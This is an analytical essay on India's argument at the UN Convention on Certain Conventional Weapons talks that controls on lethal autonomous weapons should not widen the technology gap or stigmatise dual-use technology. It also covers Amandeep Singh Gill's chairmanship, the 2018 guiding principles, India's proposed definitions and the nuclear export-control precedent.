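# India's case that autonomous weapons controls must not widen the technology gap between states

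## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and India's time in the chair

Since 2014 India has argued at the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons that any controls should not widen the technology gap between states. It has also asked other governments not to stigmatise technology with both civilian and military uses, such as sensors, chips and machine learning, or restrict peaceful access to it. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, chaired the talks in 2017 and 2018, while they were taking shape.

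Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. States dispute the definition, which matters to India's argument because a wide definition would let controls cover more technology. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, writing in a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), used a wide definition that covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, including some missile defences, sentry guns and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) already in service. Some delegations held that the talks were not about existing weapons, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

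### A treaty that runs on consensus

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states negotiated in 1979 and 1980. It had 125 parties in 2017, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The convention is a framework with separate protocols for particular types of weapon. The five so far cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and munitions left behind after a war. Parties that want to control a new weapon can add a protocol without renegotiating the rest of the convention.

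The subject of autonomous weapons came to the CCW from a human rights forum. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that such weapons might escape accountability and might be incompatible with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate and take precautions. *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict* (Gill, 2020) says that key delegations, including the main possessors and users of armed drones, then pushed to move the subject to the CCW. The CCW weighs humanitarian concerns against military necessity, which made it easier for military powers to take part. It was also suitable because its parties included every country that Gill, in a United Nations (2018) magazine article, listed as having established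 or emerging abilities in AI, among them China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States.

The drawback is that the parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favoured negotiating binding rules by September 2026, and that the 70 CCW parties among them made up a majority of the treaty's membership. Russia and the United States still obtained a weaker final text, and the delegates left the decision on whether to begin negotiations to a review conference that November.

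The consensus rule gives considerable protection to a state with India's worries. India can block a control by withholding its agreement, without having to persuade anyone that the control would widen the technology gap. UNA-UK, a British association that campaigns for binding rules, named India, Britain, the United States and Russia as the states that used consensus to block progress in December 2021. The rule also limits what a chair can do for his own country, since a text that favours one state needs the agreement of all the others.

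### From informal meetings to a formal group

The parties began with three informal meetings of experts, one a year from 2014 to 2016. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the 2014 meeting and Michael Biontino of Germany the other two. Scientists, lawyers and soldiers briefed the diplomats, who did not negotiate. According to a paper by Angela Kane for the Carnegie Council, a dozen speakers at one of these meetings urged the CCW to set up a formal group, and the chair issued the meeting's report in a personal capacity.

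In December 2016, the treaty's Fifth Review Conference, with Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan presiding, set up a formal, open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to study new technologies relevant to LAWS (decision reprinted in United Nations, 2017). The parties gave the group ten days of meetings in 2017 and asked it for a report. "Open-ended" means that every party could take part, whereas the UN groups of the same name on cyber security have had only 15 to 25 members. Unlike those groups, a CCW group can become a treaty negotiation if the parties agree, which is why both campaigners for a treaty and opponents of one took this group's mandate seriously.

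### Gill's two sessions

Gill was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's disarmament negotiating forum in Geneva, from 2016 to 2018. He trained as an engineer and, according to Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill*, holds a doctorate on nuclear learning in multilateral forums. In his first year chairing the autonomous weapons talks, the ten planned days were cut to five, from 13 to 17 November 2017, because some parties had not paid their dues.

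Gill used the week mostly for education. He circulated a "food-for-thought paper" and organised four expert panels on the technology, its military effects, law and ethics, and cross-cutting questions. He had written in the UNODA collection that the immediate aims were an accurate picture of the technology and a common understanding of terms, and that policy options would come later. Acheson (2017), in *In pursuit of the unizonk*, a daily report for the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, recorded Uganda asking why states were not listening to the panellists, who in Uganda's view had already told them enough to justify a ban.

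The group's conclusions included only what every party could accept, and a longer chair's summary recorded the rest, including disagreements. Mexico and Pakistan asked for wording that would mark the summary as the Chair's own. This arrangement allowed the group to adopt conclusions in 2017. The most important were that IHL applies fully to LAWS and that the CCW is the appropriate framework for dealing with them. China had wanted to delete the paragraph on IHL because it saw no consensus on how the draft framed the point. By Gill's account, the reply was that the CCW deals with armed conflict, where IHL is relevant whatever one thinks about the need for new rules.

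The parties kept Gill on for 2018 and gave the group two sessions, in April and August. He tried to move the group past its stalled arguments over definitions and human control. On definitions, he ran what he called a "LEGO exercise", in which delegations stacked up possible attributes of LAWS without having to choose among them. On human control, he showed a "sunrise slide", which set out the stages of a weapon's life in an arc, from research and development through testing and deployment to use. Delegations later added political direction at the start and assessment after use at the end. They could ask what humans ought to do at each stage without first agreeing on a phrase such as "meaningful human control". The slide also showed where national law, international rules and industry standards might each apply, and a reader could take it to exclude research and testing from international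 regulation. Gill later denied that it did. This matters to India's case because controls would be most likely to catch civilian work at the research stage.

The camps remained divided. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which India belongs, wanted a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, and Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate one that would secure meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets. France and Germany preferred a non-binding political declaration of principles. China told campaigners that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them. After the April session, Stop Killer Robots (2018), the coalition campaigning for a ban, listed France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as explicitly against negotiating new law. India was not on that list, or on the one in *Mind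 the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018), which named Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States as the states that blocked anything beyond further discussion in August.

### What the 2018 report agreed

The August session ran eight hours over, until 1:10 on the Saturday morning, by the account of ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that took part. Much of that time went on a set of "possible guiding principles", which, according to Acheson, few delegates had expected to negotiate. The report lists ten. In paraphrase, with the letters they carried in 2018:

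- (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, LAWS included.
- (b) Humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
- (c) States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using these weapons, with a responsible human chain of command.
- (d) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new weapon they develop or acquire.
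- (e) They should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire the weapon.
- (f) Risk assessment belongs in design, development, testing and deployment.
- (g) States should consider how the technology could help to uphold the law.
- (h) Policy makers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
- (i) CCW discussions and measures should not hamper peaceful uses.
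- (j) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue.

The group also recorded shared understandings on human involvement at each stage of a weapon's life. It set out four policy options without choosing among them: a binding instrument, a political declaration, practical measures to improve compliance with existing law, and no further legal measures. It recommended ten more days of talks in 2019 and got seven.

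Gill, the Indian chair, counts ten guiding principles from 2018 and one added later, though some accounts credit him with all eleven. The eleventh dates from 2019, when Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia was in the chair, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019). It holds that interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of these weapons complies with international law, and that the quality and extent of this interaction depend on the setting and the weapon. By 2019 the group had also dropped the word "possible" from the principles' title, and the treaty's parties adopted all eleven that November. The group inserted the new principle as (c), which moved the one on peaceful uses from (i) in the 2018 text to (j) in every later text.

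The principles are not binding. The group affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and most restate existing law or common sense. In *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), written for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, Richard Moyes complained that the first one rebuts an argument no state had made, that IHL did not apply. That is a little harsh, given that China tried to delete the paragraph in 2017. Gill defended the principles by arguing that agreed principles accumulate and leave every kind of eventual agreement open.

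### The principle on peaceful uses

This is the principle closest to India's position. It applies to "Discussions and any potential policy measures taken within the context of the CCW" and provides that these "should not hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies".

Gill's first draft of the 2017 report already referred to retaining the right to "peaceful uses". Acheson noted at the time that France wanted the reference removed because it considered the point obvious, while Brazil wanted it kept. The group kept a version of it. According to the paraphrase in Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, the 2017 conclusions provided that the group's work should not hamper progress in or access to civilian research, development and use. A year later, the clause had become a separate principle.

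It is unclear who first proposed the principle. The chair's summary in the 2018 United Nations report attributes the concern for civilian technology to "many delegations" without naming any. Acheson's notes on the 2017 draft do not mention India, but they are a campaigner's notes on one afternoon and cannot show that India was silent. Brazil is the only state on record as defending the phrase, and it was also pressing for a binding treaty at the time, so the principle was not simply a device of governments that wanted no rules. Calling it India's achievement means inferring that India proposed it because it resembles India's position.

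Article 36 thought half of principle (i) foolish. Moyes argued that no group of states would ban sensors and computers by accident, and that the earlier protocol on blinding lasers had not held back civilian lasers. He took the word "access" more seriously, because governments might class certain technologies as dual-use and then decide on political grounds who may receive them. Whether that happens depends on how they draft the instrument. The distinction is sound, and it helps India, whose complaint is mainly about access. But the 2018 text also contains principle (e), under which states should consider the risk of proliferation when they develop or acquire these weapons. A supplier could cite (e) to refuse a sale and the buyer could cite (i) to protest, and the group gave no guidance on which should prevail.

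### Chair and country

As chair, Gill spoke for the group, while other Indian delegates spoke for India. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) lists India among the national speakers on the opening day in November 2017. The 2018 report also lists India among the speakers on 9 April 2018, the day Gill opened that year's first session. When the parties reappointed him, they stated that this was without prejudice to geographical rotation, so India had no lasting claim to the post.

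The chair did have influence, chiefly because Gill drafted the texts in both 2017 and 2018. Acheson (2018), in *Effectuating our intention*, complained that his August draft introduced new vocabulary at the last moment, including "intelligent autonomous systems", although the mandate concerned weapons. The complaint is not quite fair, because that phrase already appears in Digital Watch's summary of the 2017 conclusions. Still, Gill probably influenced the broad wording of the peaceful-uses principle, which reaches well beyond weapons technology. The published record does not establish whether he was following instructions from New Delhi, his own convictions or the mood among delegates.

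Gill wrote in his introduction to the UNODA collection in 2017 that machine autonomy, like earlier dual-use technologies, could improve human life, citing medicine, education and agriculture. He went further in a 2020 article, written after he had left the ambassador's post for a research institute in Geneva. He argued that no digital tool is a weapon independent of its context, and that software has no easily policed choke point comparable to the separation of plutonium from spent fuel. He also counted export controls aimed at other countries' digital companies among the causes of mistrust between states. An Indian delegate could have said much of this, but Gill was by then writing for himself.

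What the group agreed under India's chairmanship is narrower than what India has asked for. The peaceful-uses principle does not protect access to military technology, and none of the ten principles mentions a gap between states. The group's report comes closest to India's worry about stigma when it lists a risk, raised by delegations, that autonomous weapons might undermine confidence in civilian uses of related technologies. India's warning is that controls on the weapons, rather than the weapons themselves, might stigmatise the technology.

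## What India would regulate and what it would leave alone

India first raised the technology gap on 13 May 2014, the opening day of the first informal meeting of experts. Mary Wareham (2014), in her *Report on Activities* for the Stop Killer Robots coalition, summarised India's statement as a call for more systematic controls that would not widen the gap further. Indian diplomats repeated the call in almost the same words four times over the next eighteen months.

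India made this case on 22 October 2014 in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. According to the official record (United Nations, 2014), the Indian delegate hoped that the Geneva talks would lead to "increased systemic controls on international armed conflicts", embedded in international law. In India's view, these controls should not "widen the technology gap among States" or encourage governments to settle disputes with lethal force because one side expects fewer casualties or because they can shield that force from "the dictates of public conscience". That phrase comes from the Martens clause, an old provision of international humanitarian law that protects people in war even where no treaty covers their case.

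D.B. Venkatesh Varma used the same sentence at the CCW's annual meeting in November 2014, in *Statement by Ambassador D.B. Venkatesh Varma Permanent Representative of India* (2014). On 17 April 2015, Varma changed it slightly in *Statement by PR to CD at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015) to warn of "increased resort to military force" in general. Varma kept that change at the annual meeting in November 2015.

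### Two readings of the gap

The sentence leaves open what would widen the gap. Controls could widen it by keeping technology from states that lack it. If suppliers refused to sell India advanced sensors because a weapon could use them, the states that already made such sensors would stay ahead. This reading fits the grammar, since India asked for controls "in a manner that" does not widen the gap. The Indian analyst Trisha Ray adopts this reading in *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* and connects it with India's wish to remain free to develop technologies that may bring strategic advantages.

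The weapons themselves could also widen the gap. A state that had them could attack an opponent that did not while risking few of its own soldiers, and the opponent could not do the same. The rest of India's sentence is about this kind of war, in which one side expects few losses and so resorts to force more readily. Just before that sentence, in the October and November statements, India asked states to assess how the "dissemination" of such weapons would affect international security. According to Wareham, the Indian delegation also said in May 2014 that some active supporters of the CCW were developing these weapons, which led to "interesting questions".

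The two readings imply opposite policies. If controls widen the gap, India should want few of them, or at least none that limit sales. If the weapons widen it, India would benefit from a ban that bound the leading military powers, and in May 2014 its delegation mentioned a ban or moratorium that states might consider after assessing the weapons under existing law. India's early statements probably reflect both worries, which are hard to reconcile because the obvious way to limit the weapons' spread is to deny them to states that lack them.

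### From the gap to stigma

India said little in its own name while Gill was chair. After the opening exchange in November 2017, Reaching Critical Will's speaker lists do not show India in the debates on Gill's discussion paper or on the way ahead. After the opening day in April 2018, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), India spoke only on 27 August about how to characterise the weapons, on 28 August about the human role and on 29 August about policy options. The last two days were spent on the text of the report, and India is not listed among the speakers. Indian delegates may have seen less need to argue over a text that an Indian ambassador was drafting, though a list of speakers cannot establish a motive.

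India (2017) proposed that the UN Secretary-General set up a panel on science and security to survey new technologies, including AI and autonomous systems, that have growing civilian uses and that states could repurpose for military ends. So India did not object to scrutiny of civilian technology as such. On 25 October 2018, India (2018) told the First Committee that it was pleased with the group's report and still considered the CCW the right forum.

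India then usually made its case with the word "stigmatise". Trisha Ray described it as a consistent theme of India's CCW statements, along with warnings against "premature, unnecessary" prohibitions. Anupam Ray, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, gave the later speeches. In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray, Permanent Representative of India* (2022), delivered on 9 March, he asked the group not to stigmatise evolving technologies and cited their peaceful uses during the pandemic.

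Ambassador Anupam Ray told the Group of Governmental Experts on 6 March 2023 that "India is a developing country" and that several emerging technologies had transformed its development, so a blanket "catch-all" condemnation would be counter-productive (*Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray, 2023). In a later statement with the same title, on 26 August 2024, Ray added that these technologies reduce poverty, particularly in developing countries (Ray, 2024).

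None of these three speeches uses the phrase "technology gap." They keep the earlier sentence's concern about controls but largely drop its concern about one-sided war. The claim is also narrower in one respect, because a gap between states can include military technology, whereas poverty reduction and pandemic relief justify access only for civilian purposes.

One speech addressed states' unequal capacity to review proposals. On 10 March 2023 Anupam Ray told the group that India needed time to put the many proposals before its technical, military and legal officials, and to consult businesses and research institutions, "within the realities of capacity". A large foreign ministry with specialist staff can answer a treaty proposal in weeks. The complaint is reasonable, but it supports a slower timetable rather than weaker rules.

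Ambassador Anupam Ray said on 4 March 2024 that India favoured legally binding instruments in arms control as a matter of principle, but that much more work on autonomous weapons was needed before negotiations could begin. In the meantime, India could support a political declaration based on the guiding principles. Ray also warned against using the talks to prepare "parallel sets of rules" outside the CCW, and said that any restriction had to take account of the autonomous features already appearing in weapons on the battlefield.

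### Rules for use, none for inputs

India set out its position in most detail in *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a three-page working paper of 16 May 2025. India starts from the premise that technology is "value-neutral", and so neither legal nor illegal, moral nor immoral, in itself. It therefore argues that states should avoid stigmatising a technology for fear of its misuse. It wants rules to cover the use and effects of a weapon but not "the constituent technology and technological inputs", and says states must not restrict access for peaceful and developmental purposes. Each state would implement the rules nationally, according to its own policies and requirements.

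The second of these rules, which keeps regulation away from all inputs, protects more than the third, which bans restrictions on peaceful access. If an Indian arms maker wanted a foreign chip for a missile, only the second rule would help, at least as far as a CCW instrument was concerned, because it applies whatever the buyer intends. India does want one kind of restriction on spread, namely safeguards against "unaccounted proliferation" and misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups.

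The Carnegie Endowment (2024) and Meghna Pradhan's *India and the Global LAWS Debates* (2025) both cited the CCW protocol on blinding lasers in support of the distinction between effects and inputs, as Article 36 had, because the protocol left other lasers alone. The precedent supports India on inputs but is less helpful on transfers, because the protocol also forbids its parties, including India, to transfer the finished weapon to anyone. India has therefore already accepted one rule that goes beyond use.

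At the group's session of 3 to 7 March 2025, India had defended limiting the rules to the use of autonomous weapons. Several delegates wanted the "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as talks went on, to cover "development and use". In India's *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025), the delegation replied that IHL regulates the conduct of armed conflict, so applying its obligations to design and development would go beyond its scope. India also argued that uncertain obligations that were hard to meet would stigmatise technology, stall innovation and hamper research.

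India's legal argument is weaker than its practical one. The delegation accepted that existing international law applies to a weapon's whole life cycle, including design. In an earlier statement, India said that humans must retain responsibility across that life cycle, and under the guiding principles, states are already expected to review new weapons and assess risks while developing them. India also conceded in March that a treaty can specifically constrain development. The group was discussing elements of a possible instrument, so the dispute was over whether that instrument should constrain development.

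The practical worry is stronger, since an engineer working on a general vision system may not know which weapon will eventually contain it. India still supported measures that states could put into their domestic guidelines for "the design, development and use" of the weapons, so it would accept rules for developers if its own government wrote them.

India was also wary of the word "control". In April 2015 Varma doubted whether anyone could draw clear lines between oversight, review, control and judgement. Ten years later India asked the group to delete "human control" from the text and keep "human judgement", arguing that judgement includes control and that software can also exercise control. Pradhan nevertheless lists India among the states that stress meaningful human control. This fairly describes India's general camp, between a total ban and no new rules, but India was trying to remove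 that camp's best-known phrase.

### What India counts as an autonomous weapon

Much of what India would leave alone depends on its definition. A rule on "use" does nothing to a weapon outside its scope, and India called scope the most critical and challenging task ahead. Taken together, the March interventions and the May working paper set these conditions:

- The weapon identifies, selects and engages its target with no human in or on the loop. A person is in the loop if they must approve each attack, and on the loop if they can supervise and stop it. One person in or on the loop for any one of the three functions takes the weapon out of scope.
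- The weapon is lethal in both design and use. Its makers must have specifically designed it to be able to kill, and its users must employ it in a way that has a lethal effect.
- Its makers designed it for use against humans. India reasons that the legal and ethical questions come mainly from handing life-and-death decisions to machines.
- It is not an uncrewed vehicle, or a system already in use with a human in or on the loop.

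A weapon must meet every condition, so each one narrows the category. The second condition would be hard to apply if states took it literally, because a weapon in storage has had no lethal use, and a government could not be sure the rules covered it until someone fired it. India may mean only that the intended use must be lethal, which would be easier to apply.

Six years earlier, on 25 March 2019, India (2019) had described autonomous weapons differently, as systems that would operate without human control after launch, learn for themselves and take their own decisions "as opposed to pre-programmed actions". Trisha Ray thought this was close to the British definition, which required a machine to understand "higher level intent and direction". In Ray's view, only science fiction could satisfy the British definition. By 2025 India had dropped self-learning as a characteristic, so a weapon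 that followed a program could now qualify. The newer definition better meets the request India (2024) made on 14 November 2024 that definitions focus on "real-life situations".

India's view of the need for a definition has changed too. In 2019 it told the group that the lack of one should not be a stumbling block. By November 2022, *National Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray* described definitions and a common understanding as "critical" to any framework. In August 2024 Ray said that India had "always maintained" that agreement on characterisation and definitions must be the group's priority. "Always" overstates India's consistency, though his claim does not flatly contradict the 2019 statement, which did offer characteristics.

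The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Wareham, the ICRC reported in 2014 that experts at a meeting it had held recognised the importance of human control over these "critical functions". The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2018) welcomed this focus as an alternative to complex definitions of autonomy. The ICRC's wide definition applies whether or not a weapon is designed to kill or targets people, and even if a supervisor can stop the weapon.

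### Three weapons under the two tests

India's definition excludes a remotely piloted drone whose crew watches a video feed, picks a target and fires, on three separate grounds: a human is in the loop, states already use such drones, and the drone is an uncrewed vehicle. The ICRC's definition also excludes it, because a person selects and attacks the target. If the manufacturer added software that let the drone find and strike targets on its own, the ICRC's definition would cover it. India's might not, depending on whether the exclusion of uncrewed vehicles still applied.

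India's documents are inconsistent about uncrewed vehicles. In March India excluded uncrewed platforms as examples of systems below its autonomy threshold, which implies that a drone above the threshold would be covered. In May India wrote that "uncrewed vehicles should also be excluded", without that qualification. Read literally, this would exempt most of the autonomous weapons that anyone is likely to build. India presumably meant that a vehicle is not a LAWS merely because it has no crew, but a treaty would have to make that explicit.

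India's definition and the ICRC's differ most clearly on loitering munitions. Suppose one circles over an area, recognises a vehicle from its sensor data and dives at it, while an operator watches and can abort the attack. India's definition would exclude the weapon because the operator is on the loop. The ICRC's includes it because the munition selects and attacks the target without anyone having to act. If the operator had to confirm each target first, both definitions would exclude it.

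India's answer here depends entirely on the operator's ability to intervene, but India sets no minimum for it, so the operator might have a minute to react or two seconds. If an enemy jammed the radio link, the munition would carry on and nobody could stop it. India does not specify whether the weapon would then become a LAWS or keep the status its designers gave it. India's test also does not require supervision at the moment of attack. A weapon would be out of scope if a person only oversaw the identification of targets, even if the machine chose among those targets and struck on its own.

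The last case is a weapon built to kill people. After launch, it searches an area, then identifies, selects and attacks them without human involvement. Both definitions cover it, leaving aside the question of uncrewed vehicles. If it were built to attack only incoming missiles or unoccupied radar stations, the ICRC's definition would still cover it, but India's, which is limited to weapons designed for use against humans, would not.

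India supports prohibiting the use of any in-scope weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. This would add little to existing law, which already forbids such use and which, by India's account, applies fully to LAWS. A new prohibition could still make the existing one more explicit and harder to evade, but it would not stop a state from developing or stockpiling the weapon.

India wants the group to identify regulations on the use of "all other LAWS", but it is not entirely clear which weapons these are. In March India described them as systems with "elements or characteristics of autonomy", which would include the supervised loitering munition that India's own test had just excluded. The interpretation consistent with that test is that the category covers only fully autonomous weapons that can comply with IHL in some circumstances, such as an attack on soldiers in an area with no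 civilians.

The draft's rules for such weapons included limits on target types and on an operation's duration, area and scale. India wanted states to apply these limits "where appropriate and feasible" and to treat them as options among many. It asked the group to write that states "are encouraged to" reduce risks, rather than that they "should", and to mention traceability and explainability without requiring them. It also proposed replacing "civilians" with "non-combatants", because civilians sometimes join the fighting. Under IHL, civilians already lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, so the change would unsettle a familiar term for little gain.

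In the May paper, India listed safeguards that states could adopt voluntarily, including automatic deactivation, robust testing and certification, training for operators and commanders, and exchanges of technical risk assessments. Several are technically demanding. But India proposed no inspections and no outside body to check them, so each government would judge for itself whether it had met its obligations.

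## The nuclear precedent and whether the argument carries over

India objected to unequal arms control long before anyone proposed limits on autonomous weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons, and all other parties promise never to acquire any. Five states met the deadline, including China, which did so about two years early. India, which had lost a border war to China in 1962, had not tested a device by the deadline and so could never join as a nuclear-weapon state. Its governments called the treaty discriminatory and did not join.

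On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada broke off nuclear cooperation, and the main exporters then set up what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an export control regime in which supplier states coordinate limits on sales of sensitive goods. In 1992 its members agreed to control a list of dual-use goods as well, and to sell reactors and fuel to states without recognised nuclear status only if the buyer opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India, which had a weapons programme, would not open all of its facilities.

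India's space programme suffered too. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency and its Russian supplier over a contract for cryogenic engines, which burn extremely cold fuel and can lift heavy satellites. Washington cited the Missile Technology Control Regime, although these engines take so long to fuel that they are poorly suited to missiles. Russia then sold India finished engines without the technology to make them, and India did not successfully fly a rocket with its own cryogenic engine until January 2014.

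In 2008 the NSG exempted India from the inspection condition, after a long American campaign. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. It then joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. It applied to the NSG in 2016 but has not got in, mainly because China insists that members should be parties to the NPT. The NSG decides by consensus, so China can block India's entry, just as India can block proposals in Geneva under the same rule.

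### From the history to an argument

India does not cite this history in any of the statements on LAWS described above, nor did its ambassador cite it at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference in September 2026. The United Nations' transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, shows that the ambassador again asked states not to stigmatise emerging technologies or impede "legitimate research, development and peaceful use", but did not mention the NPT.

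Among the analysts, Gill came nearest to the comparison in 2020, by contrasting software with plutonium. But he was explaining why software is hard to control, and he was not complaining about the NPT. Trisha Ray connected India's position with its wish for strategic freedom. The Carnegie Endowment explained it by the expertise gathered in Geneva, the support of the major military powers for those talks, and India's military needs. The nuclear precedent is therefore an inference about what lies behind India's words. It is a plausible one, because it supplies a reason for a fear that the statements mostly assert. Set out in steps, the argument would run:

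1. Past controls on sensitive technology left latecomers with less access to it.
2. Controls on LAWS would reach dual-use technology.
3. Developing states would lose most.
4. Rules should therefore cover only the use of the weapons.

### What the old controls cost India

India lost access to technology for decades, even in civilian fields, because it tested a bomb and refused to join the NPT. Latecomers in general kept their access, as South Korea did. It joined the treaty in 1975, imported reactors, learned to build them and in 2009 won a contract to supply four to the United Arab Emirates. India can make the good reply that joining would have meant giving up a weapon that the treaty allowed China to keep, but this argument concerns security rather than development.

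The history also gives little support to the remedy. The NPT already recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and provides for its parties to help one another obtain equipment for it. The suppliers refused India anyway, under their own export laws. A treaty that regulated only the use of autonomous weapons would likewise not oblige anyone to sell India sensors. India might answer that treaties give suppliers a pretext for refusing and their first lists of items to control. It would have a point, because the NPT requires its parties to attach conditions to exports of certain nuclear equipment, and in 1974 a committee of exporters published a list of that equipment to put the requirement into effect.

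The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 suggests that India objected more to unequal rules than to rules that reach into industry. The convention covers more than use. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of chemical weapons, restricts trade in some chemicals and subjects civilian factories to inspection, with the same prohibitions for every party. India joined at the start, declared a stockpile and had destroyed it by 2009. The convention did not end the dispute over access, since the Australia Group kept coordinating its own chemical export controls, and India complained about them until it joined the group.

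India's view of export controls has changed as it has joined the groups that run them. In a statement to the First Committee on 3 November 2022, India supported scientific cooperation for developing countries but explained its abstention on a resolution promoting peaceful uses of technology (Permanent Mission of India, *India's Explanation of Vote*, 2022). It said that obligations to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction "require regulation of relevant transfers", and noted that the resolution's sponsors ran export controls themselves. A year later, India cited its participation in the Wassenaar Arrangement as a sign of its commitment to responsible arms transfers (United Nations, *First Committee 28th meeting*, 2023).

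The 2022 statement does not flatly contradict what India asks for in Geneva, because it was about weapons of mass destruction. India claims in its 2025 working paper that states must not restrict access for peaceful purposes, but this is hard to apply to goods with both peaceful and military uses. An exporter has to judge which use the buyer intends, as India does with its own customers.

### How far the 2026 text reaches

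The GGE, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, adopted a non-binding set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus on 4 September 2026. He told the preparatory meeting that the elements characterise LAWS, affirm that IHL applies, require control and human judgement, and set out measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. Some of the measures apply during development. He mentioned no restriction on components.

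The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier version dated 18 December, is more specific. Most of its prohibitions concern use, but under one clause, states are to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. States would also have to take the rules into account in design and development. They should review new weapons, test them in realistic simulations and reduce bias in data sets.

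Even this draft would not regulate a chip or a camera sold separately, because it defines a LAWS as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons and technological components". But it has no clause on peaceful uses, although the group had adopted a guiding principle on them in 2018. A government that feared broad controls could fairly ask why the clause was missing.

Negotiators then weakened the draft. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, and that its language on prohibitions was less clear. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after a weapon has been modified, and Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a human authorise major changes to a weapon's mission. Nobody at the meeting listed the clause on manufacture and transfer among the deletions. Most of the deleted provisions that delegates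 listed would have placed duties on developers, so the agreed text probably regulates development less than the draft did.

India did less well on the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded hours before the adoption that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what its makers designed it to do, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on design purpose. India's test, whether the makers specifically designed the weapon to be lethal, was of this kind. Under the chair's reading, a weapon also stays within the definition if people give it a category of targets and let it choose among them. The chair distinguished this from cases where the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation.

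India nevertheless called the elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked the review conference to endorse them, which suggests it did not see them as a threat to its access to technology. Türkiye was more cautious. Before the adoption, it said for the record that it understood nothing in the report to affect legitimate research, development and industry, or to require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. That was one state's reading, and the elements would be clearer if they included it.

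The main proposals for further rules do not target components either:

- Seven European states proposed in 2022 to prohibit LAWS that cannot comply with IHL and to regulate the rest, as the Carnegie Endowment describes their "two-tier" paper.
- The United States and six allies submitted draft articles in 2023 that would clarify how existing law applies and list measures for putting it into effect.
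- The ICRC (2026) proposed in August to ban systems designed or used to target people, and to limit others to targets that are military objectives by nature. A ban on designing such systems would restrict development, though only of a type of weapon.

On this evidence, the claim that LAWS controls would reach dual-use technology is wrong about the texts, but it may be right about the export controls states would adopt to implement them. A state that promises not to transfer a prohibited weapon has to tell its customs officers what to stop, and a parts list is easier to enforce than a judgement about IHL. Governments already have such lists under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers certain thermal-imaging sensors, navigation equipment and uncrewed aircraft whether or not there is a treaty on LAWS.

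India belongs to that arrangement, which works by consensus, so it can block additions to the common list. But it cannot make another member grant a licence, because each government decides on its own exports. A clause forbidding parties to use the treaty as grounds for refusing civilian sales would help India most. A rule that covered only the use of autonomous weapons would help less, because licensing officers would keep their discretion to refuse such sales.

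### Developing states that want a treaty

Many poorer countries are asking for controls on LAWS, which would be surprising if such controls threatened them in particular. Fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, submitted a draft protocol in 2023. Pakistan also argued for a protocol to restrict and ban LAWS. In September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the group's draft text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, according to Ireland, Algeria called for negotiations on behalf of the treaty's African parties. At the preparatory meeting, South Africa, Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines all asked for negotiations, while India asked for "sufficient time" to continue deliberations.

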